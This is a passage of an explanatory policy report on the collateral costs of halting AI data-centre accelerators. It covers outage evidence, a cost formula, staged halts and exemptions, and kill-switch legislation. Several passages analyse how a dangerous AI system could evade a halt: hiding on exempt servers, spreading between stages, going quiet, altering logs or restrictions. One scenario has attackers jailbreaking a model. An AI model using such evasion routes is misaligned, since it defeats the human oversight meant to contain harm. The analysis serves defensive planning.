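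## What else runs on these accelerators, and what a broad halt would cost

NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* opens its case against remote shutdown controls by listing uses of the company's chips, including CT and MRI scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, self-driving cars, supercomputers, television equipment, casino machines and game consoles. Most of the proposals for an emergency halt would not affect these machines, although the list might suggest that a halt would shut down medical scanners and air-traffic radar.

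### Chips inside machines and chips in data centres

A CT scanner uses a computer to turn X-ray measurements into images. If that computer uses a GPU, the GPU is normally in or beside the scanner, so it keeps working when a distant data centre is halted. Radar systems, cars and game consoles also do most of their computing locally. Of the ten kinds of equipment Nvidia names, only supercomputers clearly depend on data-centre accelerators. The 2024 CNAS licensing proposal covered data-centre chips, not the ones in scanners or consoles.

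A service can still depend on both kinds of chip. A hospital might take a scan with its own machine and send the images to a cloud program that marks suspected bleeding in the brain. During a halt the scanner would still work, but the doctors would not get the marks. A hospital might also keep a few data-centre accelerators in its own server room. Halting a cloud company's building would not affect those, but letting operating licences expire would, because a licence applies to the chip wherever it is.

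| Where the chip is | If the operator halts a cloud building | If licences for all data-centre chips expire |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a scanner | Keeps running | Keeps running |
| In the hospital's own server room | Keeps running | Stops |
| In the cloud building | Stops | Stops |

### Nvidia's security argument

Nvidia also argues that a kill switch would make every chip less secure. If an authority can disable a GPU remotely, so can a hacker who steals the authority's credentials or finds a flaw in the mechanism. Companies can usually fix software with an update, but a flaw in the circuits may last as long as the chip. Nvidia cites Spectre and Meltdown, two vulnerabilities in ordinary processors that governments and manufacturers rushed to fix once researchers had found them. It sees a mandatory kill switch as an order to create such a weakness, when the law normally requires companies to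 fix them.

Nvidia's main precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but kept a way in for the government. Researchers found serious flaws, and Nvidia argues that the existence of the government's access also undermined users' confidence. The best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while evading the government's access. This suggests that owners could defeat an off-switch built into their chips, a different danger from the one Nvidia stresses, which is that outsiders could hijack it.

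Nvidia does not object to remote features that the owner chooses, such as software for erasing a lost phone. It compares a hardware kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The designs for hardware controls address part of this. Petrie's embedded off-switch has no "off" command for a hacker to send. Someone who stole the signing key could issue licences to keep chips running that the authority wanted to stop. To halt chips, an attacker would have to prevent licences from reaching them, for example by disabling the licensing service for longer than the licences last. Nvidia also objects to chips that someone can disable without the user's knowledge and consent. Buyers would know about a legally required licence, but they would hardly be consenting to it if they could not get an accelerator without one.

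The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because the licensing service would be one. An accident or attack could cause all the disruption of a broad halt when there was no emergency. Long licences reduce that risk, but they also make deliberate halts slower. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this dispute, since foreign customers may avoid chips that another government can stop, but that interest doesn't reduce the engineering problem.

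### What would fail in each sector

The table lists the likely effects if an authority halted most data-centre accelerators but left ordinary servers, networks and electricity on. Nobody has observed a halt like this.

| Sector | Within minutes | Within hours | Within days | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Cloud programs that read scans or draft notes stop | Doctors fall behind | Managers postpone non-urgent appointments | Staff read the scans and write the notes |
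| Finance | AI assistants and some fraud checks stop | Staff have more payments to check | New software and analysis arrive late | Simpler checks on ordinary processors |
| Scientific research | Simulations and training runs stop | Little more, for most projects | Queues lengthen and deadlines pass | Waiting, or much slower processors |
| Cloud AI services | Requests fail | Customers' automated work piles up | Customers change supplier or do without | Another provider, if it is still running |

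#### Hospitals

The most detailed evidence about hospitals comes from a different kind of failure, the CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024. A faulty update from the security company made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* describes research published in *JAMA Network Open* that found disruption at at least 759 American hospitals. The researchers counted 1,098 digital services with measurable disruptions. Of these, 239 were used directly with patients, 169 in running the hospital and 58 in research. The other 632 fit none of these groups. The counts don't measure how many patients were injured.

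CrowdStrike's update disabled the computers that hospital staff use to open medical records and book operations. A halt of accelerators would leave those computers working, since records, prescriptions and appointments need only ordinary processors. It would be more like a cloud outage, and hospitals seem less vulnerable to those. Parametrix, which insures businesses against cloud failures, compared the CrowdStrike failure with outages at Amazon, Microsoft and Google in *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024). Healthcare companies suffered heavily in the CrowdStrike failure but were less exposed to the others.

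Neither study measured how many hospitals use data-centre accelerators or what they use them for, so the claim that hospitals would be in serious trouble without them is an assumption.

Organizations could become more dependent on accelerators without anyone deciding that they should. Suppose a cloud program that sorts and pre-reads scans lets one radiologist handle 100 a night, and the same radiologist could handle 60 unaided. A halt would leave 40 scans unread after the first night and 120 after the third, and nobody would know which of them showed something urgent. A hospital that had kept two radiologists on duty would have no backlog. The fallback in the table therefore depends on having enough radiologists, and a hospital that has used such a program for years has a reason to employ fewer.

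#### Finance

Finance has the best direct measurements of what happens when an AI service fails. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of 5,868 outages at 30 AI and computing providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with trading records on Ethereum. Ethereum is a blockchain, a public ledger that records trades and the programs people install to make them. Wu followed about 9,000 addresses belonging to people who run automated trading programs, or bots, many of which profit from small price differences between exchanges.

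On days when OpenAI or Anthropic had an eight-hour disruption, about a third fewer addresses released a new trading bot. Bots already in use made 99 per cent of their usual number of arbitrage trades during outages at any of the AI companies. Wu's explanation is that a successful bot decides within milliseconds, while a cloud language model takes several seconds to answer, so traders use AI to write bots but not to run them.

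Liquidations were the one type of trade that did not fit the pattern. In a liquidation, a bot earns money by repaying part of a borrower's debt and taking the collateral at a discount. Liquidations fell to between about a fifth and a half of their normal level during outages. But they come in bursts when prices move, and by some comparisons the drop began before the outages did. Wu reports this result as unresolved.

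People who trade shares seem to depend on AI more directly. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that trading volume dropped markedly during ChatGPT outages. The drop was largest for companies that had recently been in the news, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news. Each trade also moved prices less, a sign that fewer of the people trading had information that others lacked. Not all the missing trades are a loss to society, because an investor can trade the next day and one trader's missed profit is often a loss that another avoids.

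The financial system's more essential work is settling trades and payments. A-Team Insight warns that settlement, risk calculations, market data and trading may share infrastructure with the target of a data-centre shutdown, so a blunt order could create new market risks. The warning is based on how firms build their systems and doesn't include figures on how many are exposed. It applies mainly to halting a whole building. If the operator stopped only the accelerators, bank ledgers on ordinary servers in the same building would keep running.

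Financial firms also prepare for the loss of a site, commonly by running their software in several regions and moving it to another when one fails. A-Team Insight observes that the same arrangement helps a dangerous system survive the shutdown of one building. It protects a financial firm only while the other regions are running, so a halt of the operator's whole fleet could remove the fallback along with the original service.

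#### Scientific research

Much scientific computing needs accelerators, because a large simulation could take months on ordinary processors. But the work is rarely urgent. A chemist whose ten-day simulation stops for a day usually gets the same answer a day or two late. The chemist loses whatever the program has calculated since its last checkpoint and perhaps a place in the queue for the machine.

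A halt could spoil some time-sensitive research within hours. A weather forecast is useless once the weather has arrived. An instrument that produces data faster than the laboratory can store it may have to discard some, and a telescope can miss a brief event if the software that detects such events is down.

There is little measured evidence of how a broad halt would affect research. The 58 research services in the hospital study failed because of faulty Windows computers, so their failure isn't evidence of how much laboratories rely on accelerators. Supercomputers show that some research does depend on them, but any estimate of the harm from a day's or a week's interruption rests on assumptions.

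#### Cloud AI services

Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents depend completely on accelerators, and their outages provide some evidence of the effects of a broad halt. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the morning of 3 September 2026. Individual outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that it was unusual for all three to go down at once.

The causes differed, at least in part. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about 34 minutes, and a second period of errors followed later. Anthropic reported an infrastructure problem that ended by 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and some of its services were down for about three and a half hours.

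The Memphis failure is the closest of these to a halt of one site's accelerators. It also affected other companies, and SpaceXAI apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which may have included Anthropic. In June, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was renting a whole SpaceX data centre. Colossus 1 is in Memphis, so one fault there could have affected both Grok and Claude, but no public information has confirmed that their outages shared a cause.

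A firm that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as its fallback might have had neither for part of that morning. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. Having a second supplier is sensible for an ordinary fault, but it does not help if the halt covers both suppliers, or if both rent chips in the same building.

Customers already cope with many short failures. Wu's registry lists 709 disruptions, each lasting between one and 24 hours, to software developers' use of AI models from 17 companies over 22 months. They lasted 3.6 hours on average. OpenAI and Anthropic each had such disruptions for roughly 5 per cent of the period, if each company's incidents did not overlap, though many affected only some of its services. Probably few were failures of the accelerators themselves. Where a company gave a cause, the most common were trouble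 at its cloud supplier (27 per cent), a change to its own software or settings (20 per cent) and too much demand (19 per cent).

Longer interruptions are rarer. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in spring 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study of Italian users of GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The study found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of their work over the short period it covered, and less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. This result is a poor guide to a halt today because ChatGPT was then only a few months old, other coding tools remained available, and by late 2026 many companies had handed whole tasks to agents.

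People can sometimes keep working well when their AI tools fail. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept their faster pace when it went down, apparently because they had learned from it. An automated agent can't work without a model, so it stops until its model returns or someone gives it another.

Researchers usually study language models while people have access to them, according to *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), which instead followed knowledge workers through four days without the models and then interviewed them. Four days is long enough to reveal habits that a three-hour outage would not. But the participants' colleagues, suppliers and customers still had their AI tools, which they would lose in a broad halt.

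### What earlier outages cost

Financial losses are easier to estimate than dependence, though most published figures come from models. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike failure cost the Fortune 500 $5.4 billion. It combined data from monitoring the service status of about 6,000 technology companies with information on company revenue and industry. The failure disrupted 124 of the 499 companies Parametrix considered (it left out Microsoft, whose software was involved). The estimate excludes losses that spread to smaller firms.

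Each sector's losses had little to do with its size. Computer Weekly reports estimated losses of $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for banking and $860 million for six airlines. Manufacturers, the largest group by revenue, lost only $36 million. As a share of annual revenue, the airlines lost more than 400 times as much as the manufacturers. An airline that cannot check in passengers has to cancel the flight, while a factory can often keep its machines running when an office computer fails.

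The cost of an outage depends heavily on the victim's own recovery, as Delta Air Lines' experience shows. According to ABC News' *CrowdStrike estimates the tech meltdown caused by its bungling*, Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated that it might owe customers $380 million, or about $54,000 a flight. It threatened to sue CrowdStrike, which accused the airline of using the outage as an excuse for its own failings. Costs continued after the software was fixed because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places.

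The failure at Amazon's cloud company on 20 October 2025 was more like a halt of a data centre. It struck a group of Amazon data centres in the eastern United States and, according to Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* (2025), disrupted about 70,000 organisations worldwide. Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025) puts US companies' losses at $500 million to $650 million. Most of the region's customers had trouble for the first 2 hours and 36 minutes, and patchier problems continued for another seven and a half hours.

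Another firm, CyberCube, estimated the cost to insurers worldwide at between $38 million and $581 million. Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) puts the likely figure at about $40 million. Insurers pay only part of what customers lose, and Parametrix estimates that share at 10 to 20 per cent for large companies.

Both events differ from an accelerator halt in ways that pull in opposite directions:

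| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Amazon, October 2025 | Broad accelerator halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Windows computers, wherever they were | Many kinds of cloud service in one region | AI models and other accelerator work |
| What kept working | Most computers without the update | Other regions and providers | Ordinary computers and embedded chips |
| When service could return | When staff had repaired the computers | When Amazon had repaired its systems | When the authority allowed it |
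| Estimated loss | $5.4 billion, Fortune 500 | $500–650 million, US companies | Unknown |

An accelerator halt would spare the databases, payment systems and office computers whose loss made the earlier failures expensive. But it could last much longer. Amazon's engineers were trying to restore service from the start, whereas in an AI emergency the authority would deliberately keep the chips off, perhaps for days, while investigators searched for copies of the dangerous system.

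### Adding up the cost

The pattern in these figures can be written as a sum. For each service i, let:

- Vᵢ be the value it produces in an hour;
- aᵢ be the share of that value that depends on the halted accelerators;
- nᵢ be the share of the dependent work that has no fallback;
- T be the length of the halt in hours.

If R is the cost of restarting and L is the harm to life and health, the total cost is:

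Cost = Σ (Vᵢ × aᵢ × nᵢ × T) + R + L

The table applies this to the harmless tenants of the imagined cloud site over 24 hours. All the inputs are invented. In the first case the operator halts one building, and in the second an authority halts every provider's accelerators at once.

| Service | Value per hour | Depends on accelerators | No fallback, one building | Loss | No fallback, all providers | Loss |
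|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | $20,000 | 100% | 50% | $240,000 | 100% | $480,000 |
| Bank's payments | $1,000,000 | 5% | 20% | $240,000 | 80% | $960,000 |
| Hospital group's imaging | $100,000 | 30% | 10% | $72,000 | 60% | $432,000 |
| Laboratory's simulations | $2,000 | 100% | 100% | $48,000 | 100% | $48,000 |
| Training run | $6,000 | 100% | 100% | $144,000 | 100% | $144,000 |
| Total | | | | $744,000 | | $2,064,000 |

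The bank's payments are worth fifty times as much per hour as the chatbot, but both lose the same amount in the first case because few payments need an accelerator and most of those have a fallback. In the second case, the same five customers lose almost three times as much, only because their fallbacks, mostly models at other companies, have stopped too. The cost of widening a halt can therefore rise faster than the number of chips it stops.

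Restarting the training run would add only about $15,000 to the cost of a halt. Its 2,000 accelerators would lose about half an hour of work and two hours in restarting, at $3 per accelerator-hour.

Multiplying by T assumes that every hour of a halt costs the same, which is only roughly true. Some services can get through the first hour without loss, as when a bank lets small payments through unchecked. Costs can rise after a few days as staff working without their usual tools tire. But customers may lose less in the second week than in the first if they have had time to find a substitute. A more careful estimate would use a different nᵢ for each day.

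#### A rough figure for a million accelerators

An official would not have reliable values of Vᵢ for thousands of services. A cruder method is to value the work at what customers pay to use the chips. At an assumed $3 an hour each, one million accelerators would bring in $3 million an hour, or $72 million a day.

Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month to rent Colossus 1, according to Constantin, or about $41 million a day. At $3 an hour each, that would rent roughly 570,000 accelerators. Few data centres hold that many, so Anthropic is probably paying more than $3 an hour for each, although the rent also covers the building and its equipment.

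If all million accelerators were training models and each lost the same two and a half hours to destroyed work and restarting, this would add $7.5 million, about a tenth of the cost of a day's halt.

#### Why the true loss could be higher

Customers rent accelerators because they expect the work to be worth more than the rent. If a company pays $3 for an hour of computing that would have earned it $10, and the chip stops, the total loss is $10. The company bears all of it unless the operator refunds the rent, in which case the operator loses $3 and the company loses $7.

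Other businesses may then lose more than the customer does. If a warehouse relies on an AI model to plan its deliveries, the model might cost a few dollars an hour, but late lorries could cost thousands. For comparison, the Amazon outage cost US companies an average of $50 million to $64 million an hour over ten hours. A halt of a million accelerators would match that hourly cost if each dollar of lost rent led to about $16 to $22 in total losses. Nobody has published a measurement that would establish whether the real ratio is closer to 2 or 20.

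The formula's last term, L, may matter most. When US agencies compare regulations, they value preventing a death at around $12 million. By that standard, six deaths would equal the entire day's rent. Neither the hospital study, which counted disrupted services, nor the loss models, which counted money, estimates deaths. An official could reasonably leave L out of the dollar total and ask separately which patients a halt would put at risk.

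#### Why it could be lower

Some rented accelerators are idle, and halting them costs nothing until someone needs them. Many of the others do work that can wait. If customers could postpone three-quarters of the work without harm, the $72 million would fall to $18 million.

Postponed work does not all come back promptly. Wu tracked the release of new trading programs for three days after an eight-hour AI outage:

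| Day | Addresses releasing a program, compared with normal | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the outage | 67% | 49–92% |
| One day later | 82% | 57–117% |
| Two days later | 66% | 51–86% |
| Three days later | 123% | 90–169% |

Wu attributes the second dip to software being written in stages. An outage during final testing delays a release planned for that day, while one during the writing delays a release planned for a day or two later. Over the first three days, the total shortfall was 85 per cent of a normal day's releases. The rise on the last day recovered 23 per cent of a day's releases, or about a quarter of the shortfall. The other missing releases may have come later or not at all. The rise could also be chance, since its confidence interval includes 100 per cent of normal.

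After a broad halt, everyone would want the accelerators at the same time, whereas traders catching up after an eight-hour outage could use as much AI as they liked. If the million chips are normally 90 per cent busy, a day's halt leaves a backlog equal to 21.6 hours of the whole fleet's work. Once normal work resumes, only a tenth of the fleet is free to clear that backlog, which would take nine days. If the chips were normally 60 per cent busy, it would take a day and a half.

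## Staged halts and exemptions for essential services

Much of the harm from a broad halt falls on services that stop without notice and have no alternative. An operator can reduce this harm by slowing hardware before stopping it, halting in stages, or leaving a few machines on. The operator has to prepare these measures in advance, and most of them give a dangerous system either more time or a place to keep running.

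*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists twenty measures a company can take with models it hosts, from blocking a single user to destroying the model. It suggests that developers combine them to suit the danger. Developers could not enforce most of these measures on a model that anyone can download.

### Slowing, staging and warning

A company can limit how many prompts each customer sends in an hour, or how often the model calls outside software. To exempt some customers, it needs a list of them and a gateway that can set limits for each customer. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a company's model to run agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores an hourly limit it had recently relaxed, but exempts listed customers such as emergency services and energy firms. Staff contact safety-critical customers missing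 from the list and discuss switching to other systems.

Slowing a dangerous system gives less protection than halting it, because the system keeps working. At a fifth of its normal speed, it does a normal hour's work if an official takes five hours to decide. But slowing a harmless training run by mistake does much less damage than halting it. An hour at a fifth of its normal speed loses the run 48 minutes of progress, whereas even a ten-minute halt would set it back by more than two and a half hours.

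In a staged halt, the operator stops one group of servers, checks whether the danger has ended, and stops the next group only if it hasn't. The operator must be able to stop each group separately, and the check must not depend on logs that the suspect system could alter. Someone with the authority to order the next stage must also be available at any hour. With four stages and an hour's check between them, the last group keeps running for three hours after the first stops, which could give a system time to spread. If the system and each of its copies made a new copy every ten minutes, one copy would become 64 in an hour.

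Warning customers before a halt gives a hospital time to call in staff or a laboratory time to save its work, but it delays the halt and can alert the dangerous system. A suspect tenant's AI agent could read a notice on a public status page as easily as the hospital could. The operator could instead telephone its essential customers, if it keeps a list of numbers that someone answers at night.

### Separate hardware, longer licences and fallbacks

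During a halt, an operator can more safely leave a hospital's service running if the service has its own servers, logins, storage and circuit breakers. Most of the cost is idle capacity. If the hospital needs 160 accelerators at its busiest but only 64 on average, then an average of 96 sit idle, which costs about $2.5 million a year at $3 an hour each. The operator could rent them out between busy periods, but then the hospital would be sharing hardware with other customers again.

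An authority could also give listed services longer operating licences. If the hospital's 160 accelerators held seven-day licences instead of 24-hour ones, a six-hour failure of the licensing service would stop about 6 of them instead of 40. But if a dangerous system got into those chips, the chips would keep working for an average of three and a half days after the authority refused to renew their licences, and possibly longer, because idle chips use up their licences more slowly. The authority would also need a register of the listed chips and a way to stop their owners from using them for other work.

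Long licences mainly protect against accidental halts. In a deliberate halt, the authority can keep renewing the hospital's short licences while it refuses everyone else's, and can change its mind within a day.

Fallbacks let the operator halt the most accelerators. If radiologists can read the scans themselves, the operator can halt all 160. An older AI model can serve as a fallback only if it runs on hardware outside the halt or the operator leaves some accelerators on for it. If it needs a quarter as many chips as the current model, the operator can exempt 40 accelerators instead of 160. O'Brien and colleagues caution that a company may have to withdraw earlier versions too, when it can't tell whether they have the same fault. They advise developers to define customers' fallbacks in advance and to include the right to impose restrictions in contracts. Customers would also need to practise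 the switch, since a fallback that nobody has tried may fail during the emergency.

### A staged plan for one cluster

Suppose the third cluster at the imagined site has four tenants, each on its own servers. The hospital group has 160 accelerators, the bank 240, the chemistry laboratory 400 and a suspect tenant 1,200. Another company reports that someone is using the suspect tenant's servers to break into its computers. The operator moves to the next row of the table only if its checks show that the danger continues.

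| Hour | What the operator does | What it then checks | Accelerators stopped | Harmless ones among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Slows the suspect's servers and cuts their outside connections; cuts the laboratory's too; telephones the hospital and the bank | Victims' logs and the site's network records | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ends the suspect's jobs and switches off its servers | Whether similar traffic comes from other tenants | 1,200 | 0 |
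| 2 | Lets the laboratory save a checkpoint, then switches off its servers | Network traffic and power readings | 1,600 | 400 |
| 4 | Switches off the bank's servers, after the bank has moved to simpler fraud checks | The same, and the hospital's software | 1,840 | 640 |
| 6 | Switches off the hospital's servers, after radiologists have taken over | Whether the attacks have stopped | 2,000 | 800 |

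The laboratory loses its outside connections immediately because a simulation rarely needs them. Its servers shut down before the bank's because its work can wait. The bank has four hours to prepare and the hospital six, and in most cases neither has to stop.

To compare this with an immediate halt of the whole cluster, suppose that all the harmless work resumes at hour 8. The three harmless tenants would lose 6,400 accelerator-hours in an immediate halt. Suppose also that there is an 80 per cent chance that the dangerous system is only on the suspect's servers, a 10 per cent chance that it has a copy on the laboratory's, and a 5 per cent chance each for the bank's and the hospital's. Under the staged plan, the harmless tenants would then lose about 590 accelerator-hours on average, less than a tenth as much. But the dangerous system would run for an hour and a half on average, and six hours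 at worst, instead of stopping at once. Neither accelerator-hour total includes restart time.

That saving depends on the checks, and a copy of the system could evade them by going quiet. Investigators who have evidence against the hospital's servers should go straight to the last row, as should an operator who sees the system spreading faster than the checks can be done.

Restarting can follow a different order. The operator could restart the hospital's servers first, after comparing their software with the approved version, and the suspect's servers last.

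### Exempt hardware as a hiding place

An AI system that knew the plan would have reason to hide in the hospital's servers, since they shut down last. A permanent exemption would be worse, because the system could stay there. O'Brien and colleagues describe a second scenario in which an exemption would fail for a similar reason. People use a leaked AI model to defeat the safeguards on a more capable model, and the more capable model begins to explain how to make airborne rabies. The company considers keeping it available to listed customers, but decides that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. It withdraws the model from everyone and helps safety-critical customers move to their fallbacks first.

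The two scenarios lead to opposite decisions about listed customers. The second scenario is closer to the emergencies that would justify halting accelerators, in which the AI system may be good at breaking into accounts.

Exemptions also encourage false claims. A bank has reason to describe all its AI work as essential, and a dishonest customer could rent hardware in a clinic's name. During California's power crisis of 2001, thousands of customers asked the state's utilities regulator to exempt them from rotating blackouts. Many probably believed they deserved an exemption, which makes such claims harder to reject.

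One reply is to keep the exempt pool small. This works well against training, because a run that needs 2,000 accelerators would take at least twelve times as long on the hospital's 160. It works much less well against a model that has already been trained. The hospital's pool is only 2 per cent of the building's accelerators, but its 20 servers could hold 40 per cent of the dangerous system in the earlier example, or 20 of its 50 replicas.

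Another safeguard is to let exempt chips run only fixed, approved programs. If the hardware enforced this, a hijacker could not load a different model, however many chips were exempt. Exemptions are easier to defend for narrow models. A program that marks bleeding on brain scans is of little use for anything else, but a general chatbot that drafts a hospital's notes could also write attack code. Hardware that checks a model's weights before every job does not yet exist, so for now the operator would have to enforce the restriction in software that a capable system might alter.

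Independent checks could catch false claims that a system is essential before an emergency. An inspector could ask the bank to switch off its supposedly essential model for an hour to see whether payments stop. Inspectors can also confirm what is running on the exempt servers, though a different system could be running on them the day after the inspectors leave.

Together these replies support a limited exemption for a small pool of accelerators running narrow models that someone outside the company has checked, as long as the authority can still halt every accelerator at the last stage. A hospital that can't manage without a general-purpose model needs a better fallback more than it needs an exemption.

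### How electricity companies narrow their shutoffs

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest electricity company, switches off lines in dry, windy weather to keep them from starting wildfires. One shutoff in late October 2019 affected more than 900,000 metered accounts, and a larger number of people. The company's annual total, which counts an account once for each shutoff, fell from about 2 million in 2019 to about 650,000 in 2020 and 80,000 in 2021. PG&E ordered no such shutoffs in 2022.

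The company achieved much of this with equipment. It installed hundreds of switches that divide long lines into shorter sections, so that it could turn off only the part in the wind. It also added weather stations to find where the wind was dangerous, and used temporary generators to supply some towns beyond the lines it had switched off. Favorable weather also helped. From 2021, PG&E also set many lines to shut off almost instantly when something touched them, which prevents fires but causes sudden outages that the totals don't include.

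The regulator fined PG&E $106 million over the 2019 shutoffs, partly because the company had failed to warn about 50,000 customers, some of whom relied on electrical medical equipment.

Rotating blackouts deal with a different problem, a shortage of power. California utilities divide their customers into blocks and cut off one block at a time, usually for an hour or two each. They keep power flowing to circuits that supply hospitals, police stations and other essential users, so any home or shop on those circuits also keeps its power. On 14 August 2020, rotating blackouts affected about 490,000 customers, none for more than two and a half hours.

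Texas had a much worse experience in February 2021. The shortage was so large that utilities had too few circuits to rotate among once they had exempted those with critical customers, and some homes had no power for days. The list of critical customers also omitted many natural-gas facilities, which had never registered. Utilities cut their power, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. A list of exempt computers could fail in either way. It could grow until too little remained to halt, or it could omit an obscure system that all the others depend on, such as the server that issues decryption keys.

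Halting AI accelerators differs from rationing electricity in several respects. In a power shortage, it hardly matters which customers use less, so the grid operator can exempt hospitals and cut off others. A halt has to stop particular copies of a particular AI system. That makes it more like a wildfire shutoff, in which a hospital on a dangerous line loses power along with everyone else and relies on its generators. But a power line stays where it is and the forecast usually gives a day or more of warning, whereas a dangerous AI system can move to another server in minutes and may choose one that the authorities have promised to exempt. Hospitals also have diesel generators because regulators have long required emergency power, but few have spare accelerators.

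### What the legal texts require

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill, H.R. 9917, mentions most of these measures but makes few of them compulsory. It would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules within 90 days of the bill's becoming law. According to the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the secretary must consider a graduated set of measures for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk:

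- slowing the model's answers, or limiting users' access or the computing power it receives;
- disabling one of its capabilities;
- suspending it or shutting it down;
- moving work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version.

When writing the rules, the secretary must consider fallbacks and the risk that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure, but does not have to require fallbacks or protections for that infrastructure.

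Under a separate emergency power, if the secretary determines that a serious incident has occurred, an order can require a company to stop a model, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The company's action must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, a test based on the danger that does not expressly cover harm the action causes to bystanders. The bill does not list any exempt services. Companies would have to notify users where practicable, but only after the order was issued, so a hospital might receive no warning.

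A mistaken order could take days to correct. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the secretary another five days to answer, while the order stayed in force. No reply would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives no such right to a hospital or bank that had lost the service.

The bill applies only to companies that offer others models costing more than $100 million in computing to train. A cloud company that only rented out chips would apparently be exempt, so the bill would not require the staged plan above. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside such a test and involved an unreleased model.

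At the end of November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, when unpassed bills expire. The bill has a Republican co-sponsor, and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, which may help a new version next year. McEachran reports that another Republican, Tom Kean Jr, introduced an AI Emergency Button Act in September.

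#### The British amendment

In Britain, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed emergency shutdown powers as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that the proposal included shutting down data centres when they threatened national security. This is far less targeted than anything on the American list. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net" for protecting critical infrastructure, but some of that infrastructure may itself depend on data centres.

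The UK government rejected the idea of an AI kill switch on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said the country "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*, 2026). Ministers argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if it remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. He thought one country's switch would be largely ineffective without the cooperation of AI providers and the wider infrastructure, according to a Slovenian report (Monitor, *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence*, 2026).

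The government's argument is strong against a ban on using a foreign model but weaker against a power to halt British hardware, because a halt would stop a dangerous system from running in a British data centre even if it had copies abroad.

Ministers have since sought different powers. The government's own amendment of 19 October is meant to help it learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry would follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their systems anywhere in the world. Inspections could provide some of the information needed for a narrow halt, but they would not give ministers the power to order one.

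#### California, from SB 1047 to the 2026 order

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, both in training and in use, and to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that operate large computing clusters would have needed the ability to promptly shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models, which is close to what the operator does at hour 1 of the staged plan. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

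Two years later Newsom returned to the idea (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). On 18 September he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to state law. They had to examine whether a kill switch for frontier models, continually verified by independent organisations, was feasible and likely to work. The order does not mention fallbacks or essential services. It gives the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria for approving the verifiers, so these organisations could not yet check an exempt pool.

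The recommendations came out on 18 November. They would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and would require safety testing by independent bodies, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). They are not law, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to adopt them.

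## How the cost affects the decision to halt

An official with the legal power to halt accelerators would still have to decide whether the danger justified the damage. A simple rule compares the two, using four quantities:

- p is the probability that the emergency is real.
- L is the loss it would cause if nobody intervened.
- e is the share of that loss the halt would avert.
- C is the collateral cost, which people pay whether or not the emergency is real.

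On average the halt averts p × e × L, so it is worthwhile when:

p × e × L > C

Dividing both sides by e × L gives the threshold probability, which is how likely the emergency must be before the halt is worth its cost:

Threshold = C / (e × L)

The share of the loss that a halt averts, e, can differ from its coverage, the share of replicas it stops. Stopping 48 of a dangerous model's 50 replicas may avert almost none of the loss if any one replica could cause it by sending a single command.

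### A narrow halt against a broad one

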